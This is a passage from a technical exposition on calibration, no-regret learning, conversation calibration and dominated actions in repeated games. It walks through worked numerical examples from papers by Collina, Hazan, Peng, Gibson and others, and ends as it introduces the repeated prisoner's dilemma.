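4. Record: when the day's outcome appears, add it to every record used that day.

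After its first message, this party needs only a table of past outcomes. It does not consult its own evidence again or try to guess the other party's. Collina and colleagues measure calibration error by how far the forecasts would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. By this measure, a simple deterministic method has a total error of at most 2√T + 1 after T days on any sequence of yes-or-no events, which is at most about 0.02 per day after 10,000 days.

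Calibration is only approximate over a finite period, so the bound on the number of messages doubles to 2/(ε²δ). This bound applies once the number of days is of order 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion days for ε = δ = 0.1, before constant factors. The running time of Aaronson's method is exponential in 1/(ε⁶δ³).

Parties can agree without pooling what they know. Suppose Alice sees one fair coin, Bob sees another, and they forecast whether the coins match. Both say 0.5 and the conversation ends at once, although together they know the answer. This can happen to coherent agents as well as calibrated ones. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate two agents agree on is approximately correct. For conversation-calibrated parties, the agreed forecasts are on average at least as accurate as either side's first forecasts, apart from calibration errors, and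 longer conversations guarantee a larger improvement.

### Exchanging only recommendations

Collina and colleagues also consider parties who send only the action that is best according to their forecasts. For example, a doctor may prefer to name a treatment rather than announce probabilities for every possible outcome. The parties agree when each considers the utility of the other's recommended action to be within ε of the best action's, with utility measured from 0 to 1.

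The condition is a version of decision calibration. It requires a party's forecasts to be right on average for every combination of the other party's last recommended action and its own current one. With ten treatments, each round has only 100 such combinations, however many outcomes are possible.

Suppose the model recommends surgery, but the doctor thinks medication is better by more than ε and recommends it. Since the doctor's forecasts are right on average over the days with this pair of recommendations, medication would have been better by more than ε on average over those days. Each continued disagreement therefore raises average utility by about ε, rather than lowering an error by ε². Once enough days have passed for calibration errors to become small, the number of messages falls to at most 1/(εδ) + 1, or 101 for ε = δ = 0.1.

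### Coherent agents as a special case

Collina and colleagues extend Dawid's theorem to conversations by proving that a Bayesian whose prior is correct is conversation-calibrated, however the other party behaves. They assume that she knows the other party's method and the distribution from which each day's case is independently drawn. If someone replaced the day's outcome with a new draw from her current posterior just after she announced her forecast, the probabilities of what the two parties will see would not change, because her posterior is correct. Her forecast would be the true mean of that new draw. By a law of large numbers, her forecasts therefore match the average outcome on any large set of days picked out by the round and the last two messages.

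If both parties are such Bayesians, the theorem also covers a single conversation. Each day's conversation then has the same probability distribution, because earlier days contain no information about today's case. Most conversations in a very long run are short, so the first one is probably short too. With probability at least 1 − δ, it takes at most 3/(ε²δ) messages, which is Aaronson's bound up to a factor of 3.

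Without a known distribution, the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day. For δ = 0.1, the parties may fail to agree within the limit on 36 days a year, and these may include the cases that matter most. The advantage is that δ is a fraction of actual days, whereas in Aaronson's theorem it is a probability under a prior that may be wrong.

The daily outcomes replace the common prior, since both parties' forecasts have to match the same frequencies. Suppose Alice is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and Bob is certain that the probability is 0.3. Both are coherent, and they will disagree by 0.5 before every toss. But they cannot both be calibrated, so the record will show that at least one of them is wrong. If they argue about whether there is life on other planets, there may never be an outcome to check. Aumann's theorem still applies if they have a common prior,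 but conversation calibration does not help them.

### A regulator without a prior

Economists who design auctions, contracts and other institutions also usually assume a common prior. In *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) ask whether regret guarantees could replace it. In their main example, a drug company designs a clinical trial, and a regulator uses the result to decide whether to approve the drug. The regulator wants to approve good drugs and reject bad ones, while the company wants as many approvals as possible. With a common prior, both might believe, for example, that a third of drugs are good.

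| Trial | Good drugs | Bad drugs | Share of drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | all pass | all pass | 0 |
| Thorough | all pass | all fail | 1/3 |
| Best for the company | all pass | half pass | 2/3 |

In the last trial, a drug that passes is equally likely to be good or bad, so the regulator may as well approve it. The company can calculate this trial only if it knows what the regulator believes.

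Camara and colleagues replace the single drug with a long sequence of drugs of arbitrary quality. Each drug's quality becomes known after the regulator's decision. The company wants to do nearly as well as if it had used the best fixed trial throughout, given how the regulator would have reacted to that trial. No method can guarantee this against every regulator, because one early choice by the company might permanently turn a regulator against it.

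Assuming that the regulator has no external regret, or even no swap regret, does not solve the problem. Suppose a third of drugs are good, the trial is uninformative, and the regulator knows which drugs are good. It could reject everything, or it could approve all the good drugs and half the bad ones, and either way it would be right two thirds of the time. Neither policy has any external or swap regret, but the company gets no drugs approved under the first and two thirds of its drugs approved under the second. An informed regulator can therefore be generous under one trial and harsh under another without violating either standard.

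Camara and colleagues add further conditions.

- No counterfactual internal regret: if the regulator would treat two drugs differently under some other trial, it must also make full use of that difference under the current one. A regulator that knows which drugs are good then has regret if it approves bad ones. A Bayesian regulator with a well-calibrated prior meets this condition.
- Trials that ignore past approvals: the company lets its trials depend on the quality of earlier drugs but not on the regulator's earlier decisions. Otherwise a far-sighted regulator might reject a good drug to get better trials later, and so have regret for a sensible reason. This restricts the company's method, not the regulator.
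- No private information: one of the results also assumes that the regulator does no better than the best fixed response to each trial, so that it has no useful knowledge that the company lacks.

The company then makes a calibrated forecast of each drug's quality and uses it as if it were a common prior. It also allows for a regulator that responds slightly worse than optimally. If the forecast is 1/3, for example, the company might let 45 per cent of bad drugs pass instead of half. A drug that passes is then good with probability 0.53, so the regulator does worse by rejecting it than by approving it, and the company still gets 63 per cent of drugs approved.

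If the regulator has no private information, or the company knows what that information is, the company's regret per drug tends to zero under some further technical conditions. Its average payoff approaches what it would have earned if both sides had started with a common prior equal to the observed frequencies. If the regulator may know more than the company, part of the regret remains because the company must design a trial without knowing what the regulator knows. This part would also exist under a common prior. A company with only one drug to test has no observed frequencies, so these guarantees don't help it.

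The calibration errors in these bounds grow exponentially with the number of possible states. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2024), a later paper by Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and Han Shao, addresses this by replacing full calibration with forms of decision calibration that a computer can achieve efficiently.

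## What the guarantees cost in rounds and computation

A learner needs both rounds and computing steps to achieve these guarantees, which are weak until enough outcomes have appeared. A method can require few rounds but prohibitively many computing steps, or the reverse.

### Many experts

Exponential weights takes about (ln N)/(2ε²) rounds to reduce average regret against N experts to ε, and it updates N weights in every round. A commuter who passes 30 forks on her way to work and can go left or right at each has about a billion possible routes. She needs about 1,040 mornings, or nearly three years, to reduce her average regret to 0.1, with about a billion multiplications each morning. With 100 forks, she needs about 3,500 mornings, with about 10^30 multiplications each morning.

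She can avoid this if a route's delay is the sum of the delays on its segments. The weight of a route, exp(−η × its past delay), is then a product of one factor per segment. If she picks a side at each fork separately, with probability proportional to that side's factor, she takes each route with the same probability as under exponential weights. She keeps 60 numbers instead of a billion. On a map where routes share streets, she can use Hannan's idea of adding a random amount to each street's past delay, then use a route planner to find the quickest route. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, note that with structure of this kind, or with convex losses, the total running time is often polynomial in log N.

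The route planner is an optimizer, a program that finds the best expert for any record of past losses. Hazan and Koren asked how much an optimizer helps when the losses have no structure, so any route can have any delay, assuming each call to the optimizer takes one step. Their learner reaches an average regret of ε in about √N/ε² steps in total, compared with N/ε² for exponential weights, and they proved that no learner can improve on the √N dependence by more than logarithmic factors. For a billion routes and ε = 0.1, this means roughly three million steps instead of a hundred billion. But the learner takes only a few steps per round, so it also needs about three million mornings, or 9,000 years.

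An optimizer helps far more when the losses are independent draws from one distribution. The commuter could then record the delays for a number of mornings proportional to log N, call the optimizer once, and keep to the route it found. Much more computation is needed when the guarantee must hold for every sequence of losses. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) adds that Hazan and Koren's result applies to the running time, not the number of calls to the optimizer.

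A mild restriction on the opponent also helps. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) studies opponents who must draw each case at random, with no case more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed distribution. For yes-or-no predictions, a learner with an optimizer can keep its regret to order √(dT/√σ), where d measures how rich the class of experts is. A learner with unlimited computing power can achieve about √(dT ln(1/σ)). Without the shared factor √(dT) and constants, the bounds are 3.2 and 2.1 for σ = 0.01, but 1,000 and 5 for σ = 10^−12. Some gap is unavoidable, because when σ is exponentially small, any learner that achieves the lower bound of the two needs exponential time.

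### Three measures of calibration error

Calibration needs more rounds than low regret, even for yes-or-no events. Hart's proof guarantees an average calibration error of at most 1/N after N³ rounds, which means a million rounds for an error of 0.01. A learner with two experts can guarantee an average regret of 0.01 after about 3,500 rounds. How much of this difference is unavoidable depends on how one measures calibration error.

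- Total calibration error is T times the calibration error used so far.
- Calibration distance, the measure that Collina and colleagues used, is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated.
- Smooth calibration error multiplies each day's error (outcome minus forecast) by a weight between −1 and 1 and adds up the results. The weight depends on the forecast and may not change faster than the forecast does. The measure is the largest sum that any such weighting produces.

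Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days, and a forecaster announces 0.5001, 0.5002 and so on up to 0.5100. She never repeats a forecast, so her total calibration error is about 50. But changing all her forecasts to 0.5 would make her perfectly calibrated, so her calibration distance is about 0.5. The smooth error is never more than twice the distance, so it is small too.

### The rate for total calibration error

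Hart's N³ days correspond to a total error of order T^(2/3), the rate that Foster and Vohra obtained in 1998. For more than two decades, nobody could improve on that rate, and the only known lower bound was the error of order √T that arises when the outcomes are fair coin tosses.

Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021 by studying a game on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell, and the other puts a plus or a minus in it. The second player may first erase minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to its right. The first player tries to maximize the number of signs that survive, and the second tries to minimize it.

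Each cell represents a range of probabilities, and each sign represents an error the forecaster has not yet cancelled. A plus means that it has rained too often after some forecast, say 0.6. If the chance of rain today is 0.5, the forecaster can still announce 0.6, which on average brings the record for 0.6 closer to balance. She can therefore cancel a plus to the right of today's probability and, in the same way, a minus to its left.

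In *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) let the first player reuse cells whose signs have been erased, and showed that good strategies for either player in this version of the game carry over to calibration. If the first player could always keep a fixed share of n signs after n rounds, no forecaster could improve on the exponent 2/3. They found a strategy for the second player that prevents this. The second player treats the two halves of the row separately until a move in one half erases many signs of one kind in the other, and then favours that kind. The forecaster's error therefore grows more slowly than T^(2/3), though they did not calculate by how much. They also raised the lower bound on the error to T^0.54389, which holds even if the opponent fixes the whole sequence in advance.

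*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit bound below T^(2/3), about T^0.6629. If the constants were equal, this would reduce the error by 10 per cent after a trillion days. The proof, like Hart's, uses the minimax theorem and doesn't provide an efficient method. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) provides one, but its running time is of order T^3.5 log T, or more than 10^14 steps for 10,000 days. In practice, T^(2/3) is still the rate to expect.

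### A simple method for calibration distance

Calibration distance is much easier to control. A deterministic method from Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues keeps it to 2√T + 1. The argument uses a hypothetical forecaster who sees each day's weather before she chooses between two neighbouring forecasts, 1/m apart. As in the two-neighbour method, it has rained too often after the lower forecast and too rarely after the upper one, or the record is exactly balanced. She uses the upper forecast if it rains and the lower one if it doesn't. Each choice pushes a record back towards balance, so no forecast is out of balance by more than one day's rain. With m + 1 forecasts, her total calibration error is at most m + 1.

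A real forecaster can't see the weather in advance, but she can work out the same two neighbours and announce the lower one. Her forecasts differ from the imaginary ones by at most 1/m per day, or T/m in total. Her distance from perfect calibration is therefore at most T/m + m + 1, which is 2√T + 1 when m = √T.

Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, prove that no forecaster can improve on smooth error of order √T. Fair coin tosses are not enough to prove this, because a forecaster can keep her smooth error far below √T when they decide whether it rains. If it has rained more often than she forecast, she can announce slightly more than 1/2 until the totals agree again.

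Ji and Gu's opponent makes this correction add to the forecaster's error by raising the chance of rain when it has rained more than forecast and lowering it when it has rained less. To correct an excess of rain, she must forecast above the true probability when that probability is above 1/2. To correct a shortage, she must forecast below it when it is below 1/2. Her high forecasts become too high and her low ones too low, and a smooth weighting detects this pattern. If she makes no corrections, the gap between rain and forecasts eventually reaches √T/3. The opponent then makes every remaining day wet if there has been an excess of rain, or dry if there has been a shortage, so she can never close the gap. Either way, her expected smooth error is at least 0.058√T and her expected distance is at least half of that.

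### Many possible outcomes

The number of possible forecasts grows exponentially with the number of things a forecaster has to predict. If she announces a chance of rain for each of ten cities in steps of 0.1, she has 11^10, or about 26 billion, combinations to choose from. Calibration is measured over the days on which she announced the same combination, so she needs several times that many days. The same happens for a single event with d outcomes, such as which of d horses wins, because rounding errors add up across outcomes and the grid of allowed forecasts must become finer as d grows. Grid-based methods need about (1/ε)^d rounds, up to a constant factor in the exponent, to reach an average error of ε.

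Hazan and Kakade (2012) showed in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* that smooth calibration is also computationally hard if the forecaster is deterministic and the required accuracy rises with d. Their proof uses such a forecaster to solve two-player games.

1. Forecast: ask the forecaster for the probabilities of all pairs of actions.
2. Respond: for each player, find a slightly randomized best response to the forecast of the other player's action.
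3. Draw: pick the two actions independently from these responses, report them to the forecaster as the outcome, and return to step 1.

If the forecasts are calibrated, they must be close to the distribution of the responses they cause. The players then act independently and each responds almost optimally to the other, so their strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. A forecaster whose total running time was polynomial in d and 1/ε would therefore find such equilibria in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

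Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, points out that this result does not apply to forecasters who randomize. Peng's forecaster keeps about (ln d)/ε² simple rules and follows one at random each day. Each rule announces the frequencies of the outcomes over a recent period. If a rule fails because the frequencies changed within its period, the outcomes must be more predictable over shorter periods than over the whole period. Predictability has a limit, so this cannot happen at every time scale, and most of the rules do well.

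For any fixed accuracy, the number of rounds is polynomial in d, and each day takes only about d ln(1/ε) steps. But the exponent of d is of order 1/ε², times a logarithmic factor. For ten outcomes and ε = 0.1, Peng's settings require about 230 rules and 10^920 rounds, while the grid needs about 10^10 rounds. By these formulas, his method needs fewer rounds than the grid only when there are at least about 3,000 outcomes, and at that size both need far too many rounds to be practical. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* extends the approach to other kinds of forecasts, but the number of rounds is still exponential in the required accuracy.

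*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) reduced the exponent of d to order 1/ε with a simpler method. After each day, the forecaster stores a weighted average of all outcomes so far, with weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on from newest to oldest. For the next day's forecast, she picks one of the stored averages at random, using the same weights. If the first three days are wet, wet and dry, the stored averages are 1, 1 and 0.35. On the fourth day, she announces 0.35 with probability 0.65 and 1 with probability 0.35. The method also works for the ten cities, where earlier methods needed a number of rounds exponential in the number of cities.

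The average error is at most a constant times (ln d)/(ln T), so halving this bound requires squaring the number of rounds. In the paper's most favourable case, the forecasts and outcomes are points within distance 1 of a centre, and the error is ordinary distance. The constants in the proof give a bound of about 28/ln T in any dimension. After a million rounds this is 2.05, which is useless because two such points are never more than 2 apart. The method may do much better on ordinary sequences, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

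### Exact Bayesian updating

Coherence takes no less computation. A Bayesian with N unrelated models updates N weights in every round, as exponential weights does. Structure can reduce the Bayesian's work too. For example, a uniform prior over a coin's bias covers infinitely many models, but a person with that prior needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails.

Without such structure, exact updating can be infeasible. Suppose 100 switches are each equally likely to be on or off, and a complicated circuit determines whether they light a lamp. To update on seeing the lamp lit, the Bayesian divides by the probability that it lights. That probability is positive exactly when some setting of the switches lights the lamp. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every circuit. Approximating the probability to within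 some factor doesn't help, because he must still tell zero from a very small number. Savage's theory assumes that a person knows the answer without calculation, since it follows logically from the wiring.

A no-regret learner doesn't solve this problem either, but it can work without modeling the circuit. It uses a class of experts that it has enough compute to run. Its guarantee holds however the lamp works, but only relative to that class, which is a less demanding benchmark.

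Peng proves that calibration over d outcomes takes at least d to a power of order log(1/ε) rounds, even for a forecaster who learns the true probabilities every morning. In his construction, one outcome has a fixed share of the probability for many days, then another, chosen at random, takes over that share. The same happens among other outcomes on shorter time scales. Honest forecasts therefore keep changing, and each one recurs too rarely for the frequencies to settle. A forecaster who repeats an old forecast to balance that forecast's record must give probability to an outcome that can no longer happen. Calibration that serves only agents with a few actions, such as decision calibration, avoids this difficulty because it groups days by recommended action instead of exact forecast.

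## Dominated actions and early losses that a no-regret guarantee allows

A dominated action is one that some other action or mixture of actions would beat whatever happened. A coherent agent never knowingly picks one, but a no-regret learner can do so in every round. The learner can also lose heavily for thousands of rounds and still meet the no-regret standard in the long run.

Regret compares the learner's total payoff with that of the best fixed action. A learner that always took the same dominated action would violate a no-regret guarantee, since its regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. But in a game, a learner can do better than every fixed action by matching its choices to the other players' moves. It can then take dominated actions in some rounds and still have no regret, as long as the resulting losses don't exceed that gain.

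### Coarse correlated equilibrium

*Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) gives a small example. The table shows the row player's payoffs. The column player always gets zero.

| | Column player takes a | Column player takes b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 1 |

C is dominated because its payoff is 1 lower than B's against either column. Suppose that in 400 rounds the players choose A and a 200 times, B and b 100 times, and C and b 100 times. The row player gets a total payoff of 200 + 200 + 100 = 500. Against the same column choices, it would have got 200 by always playing A, 400 by always playing B, and 0 by always playing C. Its regret is therefore 400 − 500 = −100, even though it played the dominated action in a quarter of the rounds.

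These frequencies form a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution of play from which no player gains by committing to one fixed action before hearing the umpire's suggestion. A correlated equilibrium also requires that no player gain by departing from the suggestion after hearing it. Here a row player who hears "C" would rather take B, but one who ignores the umpire and always takes B earns 1 per round instead of 1.25. The umpire could even suggest C whenever the column player takes b, which is half of all rounds, and A in the rest. The row player would then earn 1 per round, the same as by always taking B.

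If no player has regret, the frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk note in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) that this set is typically large, so convergence to it often reveals very little about what the players will do. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* that one of Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's examples is a coarse correlated equilibrium made up entirely of dominated actions.

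### Algorithms that choose dominated actions in every round

Such an equilibrium can exist without any learner reaching it, but *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs learners that do reach it. In the paper's example, two drivers choose between two roads every day. A road costs its user 1 if he has it to himself and 2 if he shares it. Each driver can also pay a fee of, say, 0.2 that brings him no benefit, so taking either road with the fee is dominated by taking the same road without it.

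The drivers use different roads, swap every day, and always pay the fee, so each has a cost of 1.2 per day. A driver who always took the first road without the fee would meet the other driver there every second day, at an average cost of 1.5. Neither driver has any regret, although both choose dominated actions every day.

To make this the result of learning, Piliouras and colleagues give each driver the following algorithm.

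1. Follow: take the road that a preset schedule assigns to the day, and pay the fee.
2. Compare: check the costs of all the options that day against a stored list of expected costs.
3. Switch: if they ever differ, change permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm and start it afresh.

The algorithm is no-regret against every opponent. While the costs match, the driver does better over each full cycle of the schedule than any fixed action would, so he enters the last step with at most a small constant regret. After that, the standard algorithm's guarantee applies. He doesn't need to know the other driver's costs.

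The construction works only if the gain from good timing exceeds the waste, which requires a fee below 0.5, and if someone chooses the two algorithms together in advance so that their schedules fit. It still works with small changes in the costs. A known theorem limits the waste in congestion games of this kind, because it bounds the total cost of any coarse correlated equilibrium at 2.5 times the lowest possible total. Here the two drivers' total cost is 2.4, and the lowest possible is 2. The theorem does not settle whether an algorithm that nobody designed for the purpose would ever behave like this.

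### What ordinary algorithms do

Exponential weights soon abandons a dominated action. Suppose one of two actions loses 0.1 more than the other in every round. With the learning rate set for 10,000 rounds, about 0.0235, the learner takes the worse action about 295 times in expectation. The probability of taking it starts at 1/2 and falls below 1 per cent after about 1,950 rounds. These choices add about 29 to the learner's expected loss, half the regret bound.

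Many other algorithms share this behaviour. An algorithm is "mean-based" if it rarely takes an action whose total past payoff is far below another's. A dominated action falls further behind in every round, so the fraction of rounds in which a mean-based learner takes it goes to zero. The drivers' algorithms are not mean-based, because they keep paying the fee however far the options that include it have fallen behind.

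Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, prove that if two mean-based learners' frequencies of play converge, the limit is a coarse correlated equilibrium that also excludes weakly dominated actions. An action is weakly dominated here if some alternative does at least as well against every move the opponent actually makes and better against at least one.

In their auctions, two bidders each value an item at 1, the higher bidder wins and pays his own bid, and a coin toss settles ties. In one coarse correlated equilibrium, both bidders make the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal probability, so the seller gets only 0.46 on average. But a bid of 0.01 does better than a bid of 0 when the other bidder bids 0, and no worse otherwise. Mean-based learners therefore cannot converge to this equilibrium. If they do converge, the price ends up close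 to 1. The theorem assumes convergence, although Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture from simulations that the result holds for exponential weights without that assumption.

The method that chooses each action in proportion to its positive regret also drops dominated actions. Suppose there are two actions, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1 between them. The worse action's total regret is negative after at most 200 rounds, and from then on the method gives it zero probability as long as the other action's regret is positive. If neither regret is positive, the method allows any choice.

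Gibson proves that common regret-minimizing techniques eliminate dominated strategies, and offers this as a reason for their success in three-player poker. Low regret doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium in three-player games, yet an agent he built with one of these techniques won the three-player events of the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. In a small poker game, removing dominated actions was enough to win a mock tournament.

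A learner with low swap regret avoids dominated actions, whatever its algorithm. If B beats C by at least 0.1 in every round, each use of C adds at least 0.1 to what the learner could have gained by replacing C with B. A learner whose swap regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds can therefore have taken C at most 1,000 times. In Gibson's game, the row player's swap regret is 100 after 400 rounds. Each driver could save the whole fee by replacing every road that has the fee with the same road without it. Standards between external and swap regret may not be enough, since Piliouras and colleagues show that one recent proposal of this kind still permits some dominated play.

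### When one elimination leads to the next

Removing one player's dominated actions can make other actions dominated. Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, illustrate this with George Akerlof's market for used cars. A third of the cars are worth $1,000 to buyers and $800 to their owners, a third are worth $500 to buyers and $400 to their owners, and the rest are worth nothing to anyone. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they won't pay more than the average value of $500. At that price the owners of the best cars don't sell, and the remaining cars are worth $250 to buyers on average. Once buyers refuse to pay more than $250, the owners of the $500 cars don't sell either, and only worthless cars are left.

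Learners can take an extremely long time to complete such a chain. In a game that Wu and colleagues designed, two players each pick a number from 1 to K. Player 1 earns his number unless it exceeds player 2's by more than one, and player 2 earns hers unless it exceeds his. A player who goes too high loses c. For player 1, picking 2 is always better than picking 1. Once he has stopped picking 1, player 2 also does better with 2 than with 1, which makes 3 better than 2 for him, and so on. After 2K − 2 eliminations both pick K, which is the best outcome for both.

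Wu and colleagues prove that if c is at least 3K², then with probability at least 1/4 one of the players has not taken up K by round 3^(K−2). For K = 20, this is about 387 million rounds. The result covers exponential weights and many related algorithms with fixed or falling learning rates, even if the players see the exact payoff of every action. Each number earns well until the step at which it becomes dominated, and by then it has built up a high total payoff. To outweigh that total, the learner needs additional rounds in proportion to all the rounds so far, so each step multiplies the time required. All the dominated numbers disappear eventually, but this may take more rounds than the players will ever play.

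Low swap regret doesn't solve this problem, because a number such as 5 is not dominated as long as the other player sometimes picks low numbers. Take K = c = 10. If player 1 picks 1 in a billionth of all rounds, player 2 can pick 1 in roughly ten times as many rounds with almost no regret, since moving to 2 would gain her 1 in most of those rounds but lose her 11 in the rest. Player 1 can then pick 2 about ten times as often as she picks 1, for the same reason. After nine such steps the players spend most of their time near 5, and they earn at most half of what they could. Wu and colleagues calculate that even one of the fastest known swap-regret algorithms might still be in this position after 10^13 rounds.

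Their own algorithm gradually reduces the influence of old payoffs. If all players use it, it removes every iteratively dominated action, with high probability, in a number of rounds that is polynomial in the size of the game. Wang and colleagues observe that this algorithm lacks a regret guarantee, and they aim for both elimination and low regret. Their players first repeatedly replace each player's action with the best reply to the others' current actions, until they reach actions that survive every elimination. The others must keep their actions fixed while one player tries each alternative, so this is a joint protocol and offers no protection against an arbitrary opponent.

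### Losses over a finite stretch

The no-regret standard restricts only the limit of average regret. Suppose a learner matches the best expert except in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where its payoff is 1 lower. Its total regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, but its average regret falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and tends to zero. A learner whose payoff was 1 lower in each of its first million rounds, and which matched the best expert afterwards, would also meet the standard, because a criterion that refers only to the limit can't rule out any behaviour over a finite stretch.

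An explicit bound is stronger. With two experts, exponential weights has an expected regret of at most 59 after 10,000 rounds, so it can't waste 100 unless it gains at least 41 elsewhere. But this bound limits only the total. Suppose 5,000 dry mornings come before 5,000 wet ones, and the experts are "always carry an umbrella" and "never carry one". Exponential weights has an expected loss of about 30 in the first half and about 4,971 in the second. Each expert loses 5,000, so the learner's expected regret is less than 1, even though it has no umbrella on almost every wet morning.

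On morning 5,001, the learner would do better to abandon its plan. If it restarted the algorithm with a suitable learning rate, its regret over the remaining 5,000 mornings would be at most 42. A coherent agent whose later preferences match its earlier conditional ones never has a reason to abandon its plan in this way. The example is therefore also relevant to consistency over time, one of the five aims of the axioms.

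### Guarantees for an impatient learner

Economists usually assume that people discount the future. With a discount factor δ, a payoff t rounds from now counts δ^t times as much as one today. At δ = 0.99, the first 100 rounds carry 63 per cent of the total weight, so a learner can't make up for early losses by doing well later. The learner that gives up a payoff of 1 in every perfect-square round has a long-run average loss of zero without discounting, but with this discount factor its loss is equivalent to losing 0.08 in every round.

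Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2009), in *Decision Making in Uncertain and Changing Environments*, ask whether an agent who discounts future payoffs and has no prior can do nearly as well as the best expert. They require this in every round, for the discounted payoffs from that round on, so that the agent never wants to start over. In their solution, the agent forgets the distant past at the right rate.

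Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Dynamic Benchmark Targeting*, give a rule with an explicit bound. In each round, the learner draws a whole number k at random from 0 to m − 1 and runs exponential weights on the last k rounds alone. (If it can blend the experts' advice, it averages the weights over all k instead.) Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the total is scaled so that earning 1 in every round counts as 1. With n experts and suitable values of m and the learning rate, the shortfall against the best expert, measured from any round on, is at most

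(3/4) × (2(1 − δ) ln n)^(1/3) + (7/96) × (2(1 − δ) ln n)^(2/3).

This tends to zero as δ approaches 1. The table compares their bound with the bounds they derive for two other ways of forgetting, assuming two experts and a 5 per cent annual interest rate. The figures are percentages of the range of payoffs.

| How the learner forgets | Daily decisions | Weekly decisions | Monthly decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
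| Random window | 4.3 | 8.3 | 13.7 |
| Weights that decay exponentially with age | 7.0 | 13.5 | 22.4 |
| Restarts at fixed intervals | 7.8 | 15.0 | 24.4 |

For daily decisions, the longest window is a little over 400 days. With ten experts instead of two, the first figure rises to 6.5 per cent. These numbers are upper limits for the worst sequence, and nobody has shown that they are the lowest possible.

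Rules that give equal weight to the whole past fail this test, as the example of the wet mornings suggests. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk prove that the worst shortfall of any such rule is at least 1/2, however close δ is to 1. These rules include ordinary exponential weights and choosing actions in proportion to their regret. Both work for someone who doesn't discount at all, but not for someone who discounts even slightly. Forgetting too quickly is also harmful. If a few wet mornings in a row are enough to make the learner favour an umbrella, it will often carry one needlessly in a dry climate. The length of memory must therefore grow as δ approaches 1, but more slowly than 1/(1 − δ).

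An impatient learner also has a harder benchmark. It has to keep up with the best expert over each short stretch, and those experts together may earn far more than the best single expert over the whole game. If it succeeds, it may earn more than a patient learner.

If the game has a known last round, no rule can keep the shortfall below 1/2 when it is counted from each round to the end. In the last round, one of the two umbrella experts is certain to be right, while the learner can guarantee only an even chance of being right. But the same rule works for a person who always looks a fixed number of rounds ahead, because her horizon moves forward with her.

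### What learning costs a Bayesian

A coherent Bayesian can also have early losses. Suppose she can use machine A, which pays 0.5 in every round, or machine B, which pays either 1 in every round or nothing in every round. She assigns probability 0.1 to B paying 1. Trying B once lowers her expected payoff in that round by 0.4. If B does pay 1, she can earn 0.5 more in every later round by staying with it. The expected discounted value of this gain is 4.95 with a discount factor of δ = 0.99 and 0.2 with δ = 0.8. She therefore tries B when δ = 0.99 but not when δ = 0.8.

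If B yields nothing, she has lost 0.5. But B was not dominated, because it would have yielded more than A in the good case. She accepted the possible loss to gain information, after weighing it against what the information was worth to her. A learner that loses 1 in every perfect-square round has no such reason, and the no-regret standard doesn't require one.

But the Bayesian's protection depends on her prior. At δ = 0.99, she never tries B if she gives the good case a probability of less than about 1 per cent. If B is the good machine, she loses 0.5 in every round. A Bayesian investor whose prior excludes the truth likewise loses his wealth to a no-regret rival. A no-regret learner that sees only the payoffs of the machine it uses must keep trying B often enough to find out whether it is good.

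The Bayesian is also safe only from actions she knows are dominated. Gibson reports a test for dominance that runs in time polynomial in the number of strategies. In a game with many successive moves, the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of decision points. Three-player limit Texas Hold'em has more than 10^17 decision points, so no finite Bayesian could check every strategy. In a game small enough for the test, a no-regret learner that knows its own payoffs can also run it and delete the dominated actions before the first round. The best fixed action in hindsight is never dominated, so the learner's regret guarantee still covers all the original actions.

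## When the environment reacts to the learner's choices

A learner that avoids dominated actions can still do badly if its choices affect how others behave later. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Each cell gives the learner's payoff, then the opponent's.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Learner defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

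In any single round, the learner gets more by defecting, whatever the opponent does. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. Over 100 rounds, a learner that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 104. A learner that always cooperates gets 300.

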